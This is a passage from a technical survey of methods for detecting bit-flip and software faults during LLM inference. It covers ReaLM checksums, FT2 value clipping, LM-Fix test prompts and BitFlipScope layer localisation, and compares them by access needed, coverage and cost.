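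Titopoulos and colleagues nevertheless report detecting 97–99% of single bit flips in a simulated chip. This is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because many of the flips must have hit stored queries, which affect only the proportions. In another 0.6–2.7% of trials, the flip hit the checksum's own storage and caused an alarm although the output was correct. The checking circuit added 4.55% to the chip's area and 1.53% to its power use.

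### ReaLM's statistical checksums

Xie and colleagues designed ReaLM for chips that multiply 8-bit integers. Integer sums are exact, so the checksums need no tolerance for rounding. ReaLM still has thresholds because recomputing a result uses energy, and the team had found by measuring errors that many do no harm.

The circuit records how far each column's sum is off and adds these deviations to get a total D. It then computes a size threshold θ:

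log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) · log₂ D

The check counts the columns whose deviation exceeds a size threshold, θ, and triggers a recomputation only if that count is above a second threshold. The designers inject errors in advance to fit the count threshold and the constants a and b, which are used to calculate θ from the total deviation. With a = 2 and b = 30, for example, a total deviation of about a million (2²⁰) gives a θ of 1,024.

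To test the circuit, Xie and colleagues simulated chips running at reduced voltage, which saves power but causes errors. At 0.72 volts instead of 0.9, errors in the layer that computes keys raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity by 18.54. With ReaLM, the increase was 0.29, within the 0.3 they had tuned the thresholds to allow. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. ReaLM ignores some errors on purpose, so a detection rate would be a poor measure of how well it works.

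ReaLM isn't meant to find corrupted weights. Xie and colleagues assume that the chip reads correct data from memory and that other tests find permanent defects. Recomputing at normal voltage corrects a timing error but would not correct an error caused by a bad weight.

### Limits taken from the first token

A program can also correct implausible values without checking the arithmetic. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the smallest and largest outputs of certain layers while the model produces the first token. It doubles these limits and clips any later value that falls outside them. For example, if a layer's outputs lie between −4 and 4 during the first token, a fault that produces 30,000 at a later step is clipped to 8. FT2 also replaces invalid numbers with zero.

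FT2 protects only layers whose output reaches the next weight matrix without first passing through an activation function or the scaling step in attention. In Llama models, these are the value and output projections in attention and the up and down projections in the feed-forward part. Across seven models and three datasets, FT2 reduced the share of faults that caused wrong answers by an average of 92.92%, to 0.25%. Inference took 3.42% longer on average and 8.91% longer in the worst case.

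FT2 corrects values without raising an alarm, so its equivalent of a false alarm is clipping a healthy value. When Sun and colleagues used the first token's limits without doubling them, this clipping caused Qwen2-7B to make more mistakes on GSM8K than it did without protection. Limits measured on other datasets also made 1.09–1.81% of OPT-6.7B's previously correct answers wrong, even though there were no faults.

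No limits protect the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because producing that token takes less than 9% of the running time and it is often an unimportant word such as "the". But in a multiple-choice test, the first token may be the whole answer.

FT2 is also a poor defence against a corrupted weight. If the weight produces a value of 1,000 during the first token, the limit becomes 2,000 and similar values pass from then on. Sun and colleagues tested only faults that occur once per reply.

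### LM-Fix: a test input with an internal comparison

*LM-Fix* combines a test prompt with access to the model's internal values. It feeds a fixed sequence of tokens through the model, generates one token and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference. It treats a difference in any of the output's many numbers as a fault, so it can detect faults that leave the generated token unchanged.

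The length of the test input matters a great deal. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16, from 500,000 random single-bit flips:

| Test input | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

The added time assumes one test after every user prompt, with replies of up to 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, the detection rate across ten models ranged from 91.1% to 99.8%. The model with the highest rate had 8-bit integer weights, perhaps because flipping any bit of an integer weight changes it by at least one full step, whereas flipping one of the lowest mantissa bits of a floating-point weight changes it very little.

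The injected flips probably didn't include the embedding table. In Llama 3.1 8B, the table has 128,256 rows and contains about 6.5% of the weights, but 1,000 tokens can read less than 1% of its rows. If the flips had been spread evenly over all the weights, the detection rate could not have exceeded about 94%. *BitFlipScope* similarly objects that a single fixed input may leave some neurons unused, and that an attacker who knows the input could choose flips that it doesn't reveal.

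The paper on LM-Fix gives no false-alarm rate. LM-Fix's exact comparison works only if a healthy model gives identical results every time. The paper suggests running the test in the same batch as user requests, but changes in batch composition can alter rounding and cause false alarms.

The program can also run the test after generating each reply, before showing it to the user. This protects the user from a fault in a stored weight if the test input reveals the fault. A transient fault could still corrupt the reply and disappear before the test begins, although the paper describes the method as guaranteeing that replies come from an uncorrupted model.

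### Finding the damaged layer after an alarm

BitFlipScope looks for the damaged block in a model that already seems to be damaged. If a healthy copy is available, it runs the same inputs through both models and compares their intermediate values block by block. It picks the first block where the difference exceeds 99.9% of the differences between healthy runs. Within that block, it finds the damaged layer, hashes the layer's weight matrices and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a 16-block model, this reduces the comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million.

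An operator who had saved a digest of every weight matrix could skip the first steps and identify the matrix that changed. Comparing activations is more useful when the weights are intact but the arithmetic is wrong.

Without a healthy copy, BitFlipScope varies how much each block contributes to the residual stream. A block with input h normally outputs h + F(h), and the program changes this to

h + α · F(h)

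for eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4. It then measures the model's loss on questions with known answers. Strengthening a damaged block makes the loss rise sharply and weakening it makes the loss fall, while a healthy block has much less effect. The program adds up the absolute changes in loss for each block and flags any block whose total is unusually high.

This method identified the correct block in all four tests on Llama 3.2 3B and all four on Llama 3.1 8B, and it flagged none in a fault-free model. Removing the damaged block's contribution raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault. These were easy cases, though, because the researchers had chosen flips that destroyed the model's accuracy. A silent fault that corrupts one answer in a thousand might not change the loss enough to be noticed.

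### Access, coverage, speed and cost

| Method | Access needed | Faults it can catch | When it acts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Weights in GPU memory | Any change in the stored weights | At the next scheduled hash | At best, about one decode step per hash |
| Checksum or norm bound | GPU kernels | Large errors in the protected multiplications | During the request | 6–13% or under 5% more running time |
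| FT2 | Outputs of selected layers | Very large transient errors after the first token | During the request | 3.42% more running time on average |
| LM-Fix, 200 tokens | Final layer's output | Most single-bit flips in weights | After each reply or on a schedule | 1.0–7.7% more running time if used after each reply |
| Test prompts | Ability to send requests | Persistent faults that change the compared output | At the next scheduled test | A few requests per test |

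If an operator tests a machine at regular intervals T, and each test independently reveals the fault with probability p, the average time from fault to detection is

T · (1/p − ½)

With hourly tests, a fault that every test reveals goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. If each test has only a 20% chance of revealing it, the average is four and a half hours. The second figure assumes that each test's chance is independent of the others, which suits intermittent faults or prompts that change from test to test. A prompt that misses a corrupted weight will probably miss it again when repeated.

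Periodic tests of any kind give little protection against transient faults. If tests take up 1% of a machine's time, only about 1% of transient faults occur during a test, and those damage the test reply instead of a user's. Protecting a request from transient faults requires either a check that runs during the request, such as a checksum, or running the request twice.

Prompts are more useful against software faults. A request passes through the tokenizer, the scheduler, the cache, the GPU kernels and the sampler, and a mistake in any of them can change the reply. Neither a weight hash nor a matrix checksum would have caught Gemma's misplaced window, but comparing replies with those of another implementation could have. Test prompts have to take the same path as ordinary traffic, because a test mode that skips the cache or stops after one token leaves part of the system untested.

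A customer of a commercial service usually cannot access the weights or activations, so the only available check may be to send prompts and compare the replies statistically. A digest from the provider would not help much, because the provider could compute it from a healthy copy of the model while another copy answers the customer's requests.
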